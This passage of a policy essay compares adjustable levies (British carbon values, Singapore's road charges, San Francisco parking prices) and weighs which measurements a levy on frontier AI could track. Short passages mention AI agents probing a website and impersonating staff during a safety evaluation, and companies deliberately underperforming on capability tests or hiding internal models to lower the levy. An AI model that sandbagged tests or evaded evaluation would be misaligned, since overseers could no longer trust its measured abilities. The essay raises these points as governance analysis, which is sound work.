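Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), in *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon*, reply that a target-based price "takes no account whatsoever of benefits". An analyst can use such a price to find the cheapest way to reach the target, but not to judge whether the target is worth reaching. Two of DECC's reviewers had already made a similar point. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, accepted the method for finding the cheapest mix of policies but thought damage costs were relevant to whether a policy was efficient. Hamilton (2009), in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy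 Appraisal*, thought an appraisal without damage costs was closer to financial than to economic analysis.

Aldy and colleagues also deny that target-based prices are more certain than damage-based ones. The IPCC's prices for limiting warming to 1.5°C range from $135 to $5,500 a tonne, partly because they depend on technologies that nobody yet sells. Target-based prices also depend on politics. Aldy and colleagues criticise Britain for assuming in 2009 that it could buy emission cuts from other countries after 2030, which lowered its carbon value. DECC had tested that assumption itself, and for one climate target its model gave a 2030 price of £78 with free worldwide trade in permits and £312 with no trade between regions.

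Estimates of abatement costs vary at least as much as estimates of damages, which is a strong reply to the complaint that damage estimates vary too much. But people find out what a heat pump costs within a few years, while nobody can check an estimate of damage in 2150. An adjustable levy like Switzerland's doesn't need a cost forecast, because the government can raise the levy if emissions miss the target. British departments do need a forecast, because nobody pays their carbon value and so they can't adjust it by watching how emissions respond.

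Aldy and colleagues are less convincing when they say that damage estimates are better protected from politics. They point out that the Trump administration had no climate target, so its target-based price would have been zero. But Stern and colleagues note that the same administration cut the social cost of carbon for 2030 from about $50 to $8 by leaving out harm to other countries. Aldy and colleagues answer that the lower figure never gained wide acceptance because it departed from standard economics. That is some protection, though federal agencies could still use the $8 figure while it was official policy.

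Stern and colleagues' point about catastrophe is harder to answer. Better research will improve estimates of crop losses and flood damage, but it may be a long time before anyone can say how likely the worst outcomes are. A model that omits those outcomes will give too low an estimate, even if its other figures become more precise.

### The science behind the climate target

Britain's 80 per cent target seems to have had both a scientific and a political basis, although Aldy and colleagues call the starting point for a target-based price "fundamentally political, not scientific". The Committee on Climate Change, which advises the government, began with temperature. It wanted to keep the central estimate of warming by 2100 close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C below 1 per cent, because 4°C could be catastrophic in ways that nobody could value. In climate models, meeting these limits required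 global emissions to fall to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes a year by 2050. The committee then made an assumption about Britain's fair share, which implied that Britain should cut its emissions by 80 per cent.

Climate science can estimate how likely warming is to exceed 2°C at a given concentration of greenhouse gases. In the estimates that DECC used, stabilising concentrations at 450 ppm left an average 54 per cent chance that warming would eventually exceed 2°C, with individual estimates ranging from 26 to 78 per cent. At 550 ppm the average was 82 per cent and the range was 63 to 99 per cent. The estimates varied widely, but they all came from the physics of the climate. The IPCC has since reported that risks increase sharply between 1.5 and 2°C, which supports the move to net zero.

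Physical measurements cannot establish that a 1 per cent chance of 4°C of warming is acceptable but a 2 per cent chance is not, or what share of the emissions cuts Britain should make. Those parts of the target remain "somewhat arbitrary", as Baumol and Oates admitted their own standards were. Nobody has comparable estimates of how the probability of an AI catastrophe changes with training compute, so a target for AI would rely much more on judgment.

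### The value implied by a target

A government that sets a target implicitly puts a value on the damage. DECC acknowledged that any decision on whether to go ahead with a project implies some value for carbon. In the example with four measures, ministers chose to cut 38 million tonnes when the last tonnes cost £60 each. If they knew the costs and cared only about climate damage, they must have thought that avoiding a tonne was worth at least £60, or they would have chosen a smaller cut.

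This gives only a minimum, because ministers who thought that a tonne did £140 of harm would also have accepted heat pumps and rejected electric vans. The figure also has to be the cost of the last measure, not the average cost. The whole programme costs £780 million, or about £21 a tonne, because the insulation pays for itself, and that average is far below the cost of the last few million tonnes.

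Kaufman and Stern are therefore right that a government can choose a target without first estimating the damage, but its choice still implies a position on how large the damage is. Publishing the implied value lets other people challenge that position. Britain's value for 2020 was £241. The American government's interim damage estimate was $51, with a range of $14 to $152. The top of that range was about £118 at the time, just under the bottom of Britain's range. Someone who trusted the American figures would conclude that Britain was paying too much for the last tonnes it cut, while someone who trusted the Swiss federal estimate of CHF 430, or nearly £400, would conclude that it should do more. A minister defending £241 against the American figures would have to say which harms missing from those figures made up the difference.

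The inference is weaker if ministers had other reasons for the target. Price and colleagues mention a political desire to show leadership on climate change, and Britain also had treaty obligations. Ministers may also have been wrong about the costs. DECC's six rankings in 2009 imply minimum values from £33 to £92 for the same target.

Even a correctly calculated value is not evidence that the target is right. If heat pumps cost twice as much, the value in the example would rise to £120, but a tonne of carbon would do no more harm. A minister who cited the £120 to defend the target would be arguing in a circle, because the £120 was derived from the target.

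DECC recognised this problem and kept the social cost of carbon for judging the targets. Its target-based value for 2050 was £200 a tonne. The Stern Review's damage estimate for that year, if the world took no action on climate change, was about £180, though DECC considered the comparison only illustrative. If the two figures differed enough to cast doubt on the climate goal, DECC wanted the government to change the target openly rather than adjust the carbon value and leave the target in place.

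## Singapore's road charges, reset by measured traffic speed

Singapore has charged drivers to use busy roads at busy times since 1998, under a system called Electronic Road Pricing. Unlike Britain's carbon value, these charges are real payments. Every three months the Land Transport Authority (LTA) checks traffic speeds and changes some of the charges.

A Pigouvian road charge would equal the cost of the delay that one more car causes to everyone else. In *Congestion Control in Singapore*, Theseira considers an exact calculation intractable, partly because drivers who avoid one road can slow down another. An earlier scheme had shown how hard it was to choose a charge in advance. In 1975 planners charged private cars S$3 a day to enter the city centre during the morning peak, aiming to keep about a quarter of them out. The number of cars fell by 76 per cent, from 32,421 to 7,727. Traffic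 built up on roads around the centre and in the half-hours before and after the charging period. Economists generally concluded that the charge was too high, but the government seems to have liked the result and had raised the charge to S$5 by 1980.

### How the LTA changes a charge

Drivers now pay each time they pass a charging point, at a rate that depends on the place, time of day and vehicle size. The Ministry of Transport's page *How ERP works as a speed booster* gives the target speeds.

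| | Expressways | Other main roads | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow | Below 45 km/h | Below 20 km/h | Rises |
| Within the target band | 45 to 65 km/h | 20 to 30 km/h | Stays the same |
| Too fast | Above 65 km/h | Above 30 km/h | Falls |

The charge falls when traffic is fast because a nearly empty road is also a waste. As a road fills up, more cars get through each minute, until crowding slows traffic so much that fewer do. *The Singapore experience* (Chin, 2010) explains that the LTA measured this relationship on its own roads and set the lower limits close to the speeds at which the most cars get through. The LTA therefore did not need to know how drivers respond to a price.

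The upper limits help keep the charges stable. According to Chin, who worked at the LTA, a narrow band would probably make the charges swing up and down at every review. Suppose that adding S$1 to a charge raises the speed by 8 km/h. Traffic moving at 43 km/h would then speed up to 51, which is within the band, so the charge would stay the same. If the band were only 45 to 50, the LTA would remove the extra dollar at the next review, the speed would drop back to 43, and the cycle would repeat. To prevent this, the band has to be wider than the change in speed that one fixed step causes.

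Until 2008, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) checked whether average speeds fell within the target band. The LTA's *Measures To Manage Road Usage* (2008) replaced the average with what it called the 85th percentile speed, so that drivers could expect smooth traffic at least 85 per cent of the time. Suppose traffic on an expressway moves at 50 km/h on 16 days out of 20 and at 35 km/h on the other four. The average is 47 km/h, which is within the band, but the road fails the new test because traffic reaches the band's minimum of 45 km/h on only 80 per cent of days. The change made the target stricter without altering any of the four speeds in the table.

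The LTA also raised the usual step from 50 cents to S$1 in 2008, because drivers had become less sensitive to the old amounts. A fixed step has less effect as the charge grows. The California Air Resources Board's *Road Pricing* (2025) reports that a 10 per cent rise in a toll typically cuts traffic on the road by 3 per cent. At that rate, raising the charge from S$2 to S$3 would cut traffic by about 11 per cent, but raising it from S$4 to S$5 would cut traffic by less than 7 per cent.

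### The latest reviews

The Land Transport Authority (LTA) has raised the 6.30 to 7 pm charge at one point on the Ayer Rajah Expressway in two steps, from S$1 to S$2 (*Revised ERP Rates from 1 September 2025*) and then to S$3 (*Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026*). In November 2026 it announced further increases of S$1 on two expressways from 4 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *ERP rates to go up at 2 expressways from Jan 4*, 2026). One charge on the Pan Island Expressway will go from S$4 to S$5.

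The LTA also cuts some charges before traffic changes. It reduced them at 12 locations for the school holidays at the end of 2026 because it expected fewer cars. Anticipating a regular change like this keeps the LTA from reacting a quarter too late, when school has resumed.

Unlike the Swiss levy, the charges can fall, even to zero. The LTA suspended all of them in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. By August 2022 it was charging in 35 time slots, compared with 173 before the pandemic, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Rationale*.

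The reviews do not change charges automatically. Traffic speeds around Orchard Road, the main shopping district, were below their band from October 2025, but the LTA did not bring back a weekday charge of S$1 until September 2026, according to its *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026*. Saturday traffic there had been too slow for just as long, and in November the LTA was still deciding whether to charge for it.

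Satellite-based charging begins on 1 January 2027, according to CNA's *ERP gantries come down as Singapore prepares for satellite-based charging* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Starts ERP Gantry Changes Ahead of 2027 Satellite Charging* (2026) reports that a unit in each vehicle will use satellite positions to collect the charge, and that the LTA expects to have removed or modified all 95 of its roadside gantries by June. The government has said it will keep setting rates by traffic speed.

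Drivers may notice a charge less when there is no gantry in front of them. A member of Parliament raised this in March 2026, and the Ministry of Transport replied in *Impact of ERP Gantry Removal on Motorist Behaviours and Reducing Congestion* (2026) that the LTA was studying how drivers behave under the new system. An adjustable charge would partly correct for this anyway, because if drivers responded less, traffic would slow and the charge would rise.

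### An adjustment on the Central Expressway

In August 2005 the LTA began charging evening traffic on the Central Expressway, which runs north from the city to large residential areas. Traffic fell by about a quarter at first. But Chin writes that drivers gradually came back, and that many left the expressway just before the gantry, which caused jams on the stretch leading up to it.

In October 2007 traffic on that stretch moved at 34 km/h between 6 and 7 pm, 11 km/h below the band. The LTA added a gantry there in November, when the charge at a new gantry normally started at S$1. Traffic fell by 10 per cent and speeds rose to as much as 50 km/h, according to *Speech by Mr Raymond Lim, Minister for Transport* (Lim, 2008). This speed was inside the band, so the rule required no further change. Chin reports a larger fall in traffic, about 20 per cent, for the whole charging period from 5.30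 to 10.30 pm.

Removing only a tenth of the cars raised the speed by nearly half because the road had been so crowded that each car slowed many others. Lim told Parliament that a shift of 5 to 10 per cent is enough to relieve a congested road. This makes the LTA's task easier, because the charge will work even if most drivers don't change their trips.

### Evidence on speed and traffic

From 2005 to 2014, average peak-hour speeds stayed between 61 and 64 km/h on expressways and between 27 and 29 km/h in the centre and on other main roads, while the number of private cars grew by a third. Theseira calls this remarkable but points out that Singapore was also improving its roads. He found no official study of the system's economic effects, and he thinks researchers have hardly investigated whether speed targets lead to the best outcome.

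The government's figures mostly compare speeds before and after charge increases. The Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Update on Improvement* (2022) reports that speeds rose by an average of 13 per cent on parts of the Central Expressway after charges went up in August 2022. This comparison may overstate the effect of the higher charges, because the LTA raises charges where traffic has recently been slow, and some of those roads would have recovered anyway.

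Researchers have also used the rate changes to study how people respond. *Modelling the effects of road pricing on traffic in Singapore* (Olszewski and Xie, 2005) found that car drivers responded more than drivers of other vehicles, and that the response was stronger on expressways than at the entrances to the city centre. The right size of rate change may therefore differ between roads, which is a reason to adjust each charge separately. *Impact of electronic road pricing (ERP) changes on transport modal choice* (Agarwal and Koo, 2016) found that a S$1 increase raised morning bus use in the affected areas by 12 to 20 per cent.

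The basis of the charge could matter more than its size. When Electronic Road Pricing replaced the daily licence in 1998, most drivers paid less, yet traffic into the centre fell by 10 to 15 per cent. The licence had let drivers enter as often as they liked for one payment, and Chin reports that about 23 per cent of trips were free repeat entries. The new system charged for every entry, and many office workers stopped driving to lunch.

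### Parking prices in San Francisco

San Francisco tried a similar method on parking, with a better experimental design. In the SFpark trial, which ran from 2011 to 2013, the city's transport agency put sensors in about 7,000 metered spaces and set prices by block and time of day. It wanted 60 to 80 per cent of the spaces on each block to be occupied, so that a driver could usually find a free one. The agency raised the hourly price by 25 cents on blocks that were fuller than that and lowered it by 25 cents on emptier ones, or by 50 cents when occupancy was under 30 per cent.

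The agency adjusted prices in ten rounds over two years. Gregory Pierce and Donald Shoup (2013), in *Getting the Prices Right*, examined 5,294 price changes on individual blocks during the first year and found an average price elasticity of 0.4. Elasticity varied greatly between blocks, and on some, occupancy rose after the price did, presumably because something else had changed in the neighbourhood.

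Suppose a block is 90 per cent full at $2.50 an hour. With an elasticity of 0.4, four increases would bring it just under 80 per cent, at a price of $3.50. With an elasticity of 0.1, the price would have to go above $8, which is more than the trial's maximum of $6. The agency could start raising the price without knowing the block's elasticity, but on the less responsive block it would reach the maximum and miss the target.

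Occupancy moved toward the target but did not reach it everywhere. The agency's 2014 evaluation found that blocks in the trial met the target 31 per cent more often than before, while blocks in comparison areas met it 6 per cent more often. A block that had met the target 30 per cent of the time, for example, would meet it about 39 per cent of the time after a 31 per cent increase. Adam Millard-Ball, Rachel Weinberger and Robert Hampshire (2014), in *Is the Curb 80% Full or 20% Empty?*, concluded that the changes had halved the amount of driving in search of a space. The average meter price fell from $2.69 to $2.58 an hour.

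### Why frequent adjustment works on roads

The LTA can see the effect of a charge quickly. It measures speeds with traffic cameras and the satellite positioning in taxis, as the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2017) describes. Its November 2026 decision used traffic data from October. Drivers who have sat in the jam themselves have little reason to dispute the figures. They can also respond the next morning by leaving earlier or taking a bus, whereas a Swiss household may have to replace its boiler.

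Speed is also a nearly direct measure of the harm the charge is meant to reduce, which is delay. Carbon emissions, by contrast, lead to harm only later. The LTA still had to choose its speed band, but it could base the lower limit on a measured property of the road.

A wrong charge does little damage before the next review. If a charge is too low and traffic on a 5-kilometre stretch moves at 35 km/h instead of 45, each trip takes about two minutes longer. Someone who drives it every weekday loses about two hours over the quarter. Also, nobody has bought equipment that will be useless when the charge changes.

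A driver who knew that the LTA would review October's traffic could not influence the charge by staying off the road that month, because theirs would be one car among thousands. A company that owned a third of the cars might find it worthwhile to keep them off the road, and each of the few companies that would pay a levy on frontier AI training might have a similar incentive to influence its rate.

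Singapore's law also makes it easy to change the charges often. The transport minister can do so by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, but has to publish every change in the official gazette. Theseira thinks this requirement may be one reason Singapore has not tried charges that change from minute to minute with the traffic.

### Fairness and displaced traffic

Many Singaporeans suspected the charges were meant to raise money. Lim replied in 2008 that they brought in about S$100 million a year, while the government had given up more than S$1.2 billion a year by cutting taxes on owning vehicles. The comparison is persuasive about revenue, but it doesn't help drivers whose own costs rose.

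Others wanted exemptions for family trips or for taxis. Lim asked whether a parent driving children to school deserved an exemption more than a neighbour driving to work, and argued that everyone on a congested road adds to the congestion and should pay. Baumol and Oates's theorem supports him on cost, because a uniform charge removes the trips that people value least in money. But a richer driver will pay more to save the same ten minutes, so the people who give up their trips may simply have less money. This matters less in Singapore than elsewhere, because it had only about 90 private cars per 1,000 people in 2019 and bus passengers benefit from faster roads.

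Shopkeepers feared that charges around Orchard Road would keep customers away. Chin reports that after the LTA redesigned the charges there in 2005, through traffic fell from about 35 to 20 per cent of the total, and slightly more cars used the district's car parks. But an increase in charges in November 2010 seems to have hurt shops. *Impact of electronic road pricing on real estate prices in Singapore* (Agarwal, Koo and Sing, 2015) found that shop property prices inside the charging areas fell by 19 per cent relative to those outside after the increase. The LTA's speed target does not account for such losses.

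In 2022 Leon Perera, an opposition member of Parliament, asked how many drivers avoided the charges by taking longer routes on smaller roads, how many switched to public transport and how many stayed at home. The Ministry of Transport's reply, *Electronic Road Pricing Charges' Effect on Drivers' Decision on Route* (2022), gave no breakdown. It said that some drivers do change their route, time or means of travel, and that the LTA monitors traffic across the road network but does not track individuals.

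Monitoring the whole network is a reasonable safeguard, because the LTA can add a charge wherever displaced traffic causes a new jam. However, doing so took more than two years on the Central Expressway.

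## What an AI levy could be adjusted to

Nothing in AI development is both as easy to measure and as closely tied to the harm as traffic speed is on Singapore's roads. Sammet and Wale, who proposed a tax on training data at an AI governance hackathon, wanted its rate "continuously adjusted" as AI advanced, but they did not say which measurement the adjustments should be based on.

The environmental and traffic cases suggest five tests for a target measure:

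1. Someone other than the taxpayer can observe it. Colombian firms could slow the rise of their waste-water fee by hiding discharges.
2. It moves before the harm does, with enough time left for a new rate to take effect.
3. It responds to the levy. Otherwise the rate climbs to its legal maximum and achieves nothing.
4. It tracks the risk, so that meeting the target makes people safer.
5. It is costly to game. The cheapest way to lower the reading should be to do less of the dangerous activity.

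### The largest training runs

One candidate is the annual growth in frontier training compute. The main public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

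Someone has probably trained a larger model since. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know the model's size, they multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six, roughly the number of operations each parameter needs per token. Otherwise they estimate it from the number of chips, how long the chips ran and what percentage of their maximum speed they averaged, though satellite photographs of the building don't show the last two. An Nvidia H100 chip can theoretically perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a company runs 100,000 of them for 100 days at an average of 40 per cent of that speed, the training run uses about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 per cent, it uses half as much.

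Epoch AI labels each estimate of training compute as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. These errors largely average out over six years of data, but even a factor of 3 is too large for a yearly test. If compute grows fivefold but the first estimate is three times too low and the second three times too high, measured growth is 45-fold. If the errors are reversed, compute appears to shrink by almost half. A worse problem is that Epoch AI inferred some estimates partly from benchmark scores, including the one for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model. These estimates cannot show whether compute still tracks capability.

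A tax authority could require companies to report their compute, and governments already collect some of these figures. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. It must also keep a record of the compute used, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Developers of these models must publish safety information and report critical incidents, but the law does not require them to report their FLOP.

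Neither law produces the yearly series that a levy would need. A threshold only separates the models above it from those below, and this becomes less useful as more models pass it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and projects that about 30 will have done so by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But the European rule would need only a modest extension, under which companies reported the total compute for each large run once a year.

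Someone would then have to define training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that any compute threshold raises. Does the computing used to generate artificial training data count? If a run fails and the company restarts it from a saved copy, does the lost part count? What if a model goes on learning while customers use it? Ball and Ramakrishnan think each question has too many possible answers, and that companies would organise their training around whichever ones the law chose. A levy would give companies a stronger reason to do so than a reporting rule, because each answer would change how much they paid.

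Training compute passes the tests of timing and response. Companies order chips long before a model exists, and they buy fewer when computing costs more. But growth in training compute may slow for reasons unrelated to the levy. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit companies should reach around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and the other sources of growth continued unchanged, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. A government with a target of fourfold growth could then credit the levy for a slowdown it didn't cause.

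### How methods outrun compute

The central weakness of compute as a target is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same computing produce a more capable model. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × improvement in methods

If companies double their training compute in a year when methods improve threefold, effective compute grows sixfold. With the same improvement in methods, effective compute grows 15-fold if training compute grows fivefold, as it does today. If companies froze their training compute, effective compute would still grow threefold.

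A threefold improvement a year is close to the usual estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. The 95 per cent interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used scores on many different tests instead, and its estimates are consistent with the earlier ones.

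Methods may not keep improving at threefold a year. A study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If methods everywhere made two years' progress in one, they would improve ninefold a year. To keep effective compute from growing more than sixfold a year, a government would then have to make training compute shrink by a third each year.

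Reinforcement learning has loosened the link further. In pre-training, which used to take nearly all the compute, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained this way. It scores 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, against 129 for the company's earlier flagship, GPT-4o. The following February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much bigger model that relied on pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found it disappointing. It scored 138, while the small reasoning model o3-mini had reached 141 a month earlier.

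Companies can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5, although the uncertainty intervals of the two overlap. The best score in the industry rises by that much in about eleven weeks. Such computing is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

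The combined effect appears in the best ECI score, which has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90 per cent from April 2024. Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after, so a government that watched only compute would have missed the acceleration.

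The link could plausibly tighten again. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, attributes the acceleration to companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a tiny base. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute, it can grow no faster than total compute, and progress should slow. The analysis predicted this slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures from November 2026 don't show it yet.

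### Research compute

The final training run uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Those experiments produce better methods, so a target for all R&D compute would cover part of the algorithmic progress that a target for final runs misses. It would also remove most of the arguments about whether to count failed runs and synthetic data, because the compute used for both would be included.

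Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity fairly well from statements about electrical power, financial filings and the size of its data centres. Epoch AI expresses these totals in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same work.

| Company | Computing used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
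| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

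These totals include the computing that serves customers, and the part that goes to R&D is much harder to observe. Reports suggest that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025. If the company reclassified ten percentage points of its total computing from "research" to "serving customers" on its tax return, its declared R&D compute would fall by a fifth with no change in what it actually did. An electricity meter measures both uses together, and sometimes they are the same activity. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model to produce answers, as serving customers does. Faivre and Cen raise a similar question about electricity, asking whether a search counts as AI if its results later become training data.

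OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so an auditor could compare their records with those of their cloud providers. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips, so the only other records are the parent company's.

Even the unit for measuring computing capacity is open to argument. H100 equivalents count 8-bit operations, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times over a recent year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. A levy that counted only operations would push companies toward chips that do more agent work per operation.

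### Capability indices

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a government could measure capability directly. The ECI assumes that each model has a capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such models, the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were not given the same tests, as long as enough other models link them, much as two chess players can have comparable ratings without having played each other.

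The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calls absolute values meaningless. Differences between scores are meaningful, so a levy would have to be adjusted to growth. The best score rose 15 points, from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, but each score has a 90 per cent interval of about 3 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the 90 per cent interval for the gain is about 11 to 19 points. If the target had been 12 points, nobody could have said with confidence whether companies had exceeded it.

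Past scores also change. Epoch AI refits the whole model when new data arrive, and in November 2026 it switched to a different statistical method. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in one of its tables and 153.06 in another. A difference of about a point matters little in research but could decide a tax rate, so the law would have to specify which edition of the index counted.

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the time a human expert needs to do a task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that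 take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

The horizon of any one model is quite uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that its choice of tasks often causes an error of a factor of 2 in either direction, because it had only about 230 tasks, covering lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. The curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an official horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down.

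Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that affects every model alike cancels out of the trend. This is encouraging for an adjustable levy, which needs only the trend. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same growth target could therefore be stricter at some levels than at others.

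Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model's expected score rises from 50 to 88 per cent as its capability goes from 150 to 160, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent between 170 and 180. On a test of 200 questions, that second gain is three questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide it. A government that relied on an old benchmark would therefore see almost no progress among the most capable models, even if they were still improving.

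Replacements are hard to build. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentions the difficulty of measurement alongside the progress. The update added longer tasks and some that call for judgment, where models did worse. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A levy tied only to coding tasks would overstate progress on work that calls for judgment.

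Today companies want high scores, and some train models on material resembling the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A levy that rose with capability would give companies a reason to want low scores instead. A company could train a model to fail selected questions, or test it with poor tools and too little time for reasoning. Testers can try to draw out a model's full ability, as METR does, but the company would have a financial reason to hide it.

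The simplest way for a company to evade the levy is to keep its best model unreleased. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. METR's November update covers public models, and the ECI scores also come mostly from public models. If those scores set the rate, a company could lower it by using its best model only internally, to speed up research on the next one. The law would have to require tests of internal models too. At least one company already runs such tests; Anthropic tracks the slope of its own version of the index, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

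### Tests for dangerous capabilities

General capability is still only an indirect measure of danger, since a model could improve a great deal at law or poetry without making a catastrophe more likely. Companies, government institutes and non-profits therefore test for specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, escaping human control or automating AI research. Of all the candidates, these tests come closest to measuring the risk itself while still giving some warning.

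An index of cyber capability already exists. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a version of the ECI built on hacking tests, and finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. If a frontier model shows a dangerous skill today, a government therefore has about half a year before anyone can download an equivalent. Because a tax can't undo the release of a model's weights, a rate that changes only once a year would often change too late.

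Many of these tests also give only a yes-or-no result, such as whether a model seriously helps an amateur trying to make a pathogen. The levy could have nothing to respond to for months, and once a model did give such help, a small rise in the rate would be plainly inadequate. Oates and Baumol wanted a firm limit near a threshold of this kind, with a charge only as a supplement. Testers also have good reason to keep questions about pathogens secret, but a company that faces a higher tax because of its model's answers will want to see the questions, and a court may agree that it should.

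### Reported incidents

Adjusting the levy to a count of actual harm would avoid the argument about whether a test predicts harm. Developers of the largest models must now report serious incidents to the AI Office in Europe and to the emergency services office in California, where the deadline is normally 15 days. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

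Such events are too rare to guide adjustments to the levy. Suppose that one happens every five years on average, and the danger then doubles. The chance of a year without any falls only from 82 to 67 per cent, so the most likely number in a year is still zero. For the worst outcomes, it would be too late to adjust the levy after the first one.

Smaller incidents are more frequent but harder to define. In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an outside company's safety evaluation, but no private data leaked. One regulator might log that as three serious incidents and another as none. The count could also rise because reporting improved, and a levy that rose with it would penalize companies for reporting candidly.

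Surveys of the public do not depend on companies' honesty. In polls that Epoch AI ran with the research firm Ipsos, American adults were no more likely to have experienced a cyber incident in September 2026 than in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but it is no evidence about rare attacks on a power grid, which a poll would miss until one succeeded.

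### What could justify a number

Even a perfect measure would need a target. Climate policy has a temperature goal, from which scientists can work back to emissions. AI has no agreed safe level of capability or rate of growth, and the thresholds already in law don't supply one. The sponsors of an earlier California bill chose the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as a rough way to cover the next generation of models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research identified that amount as dangerous.

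The best candidate for a reason is that AI should advance no faster than people can test it and build safeguards against what they find. This can be written as a formula:

allowed growth = capability gain that existing safeguards can absorb ÷ time needed to test and renew them

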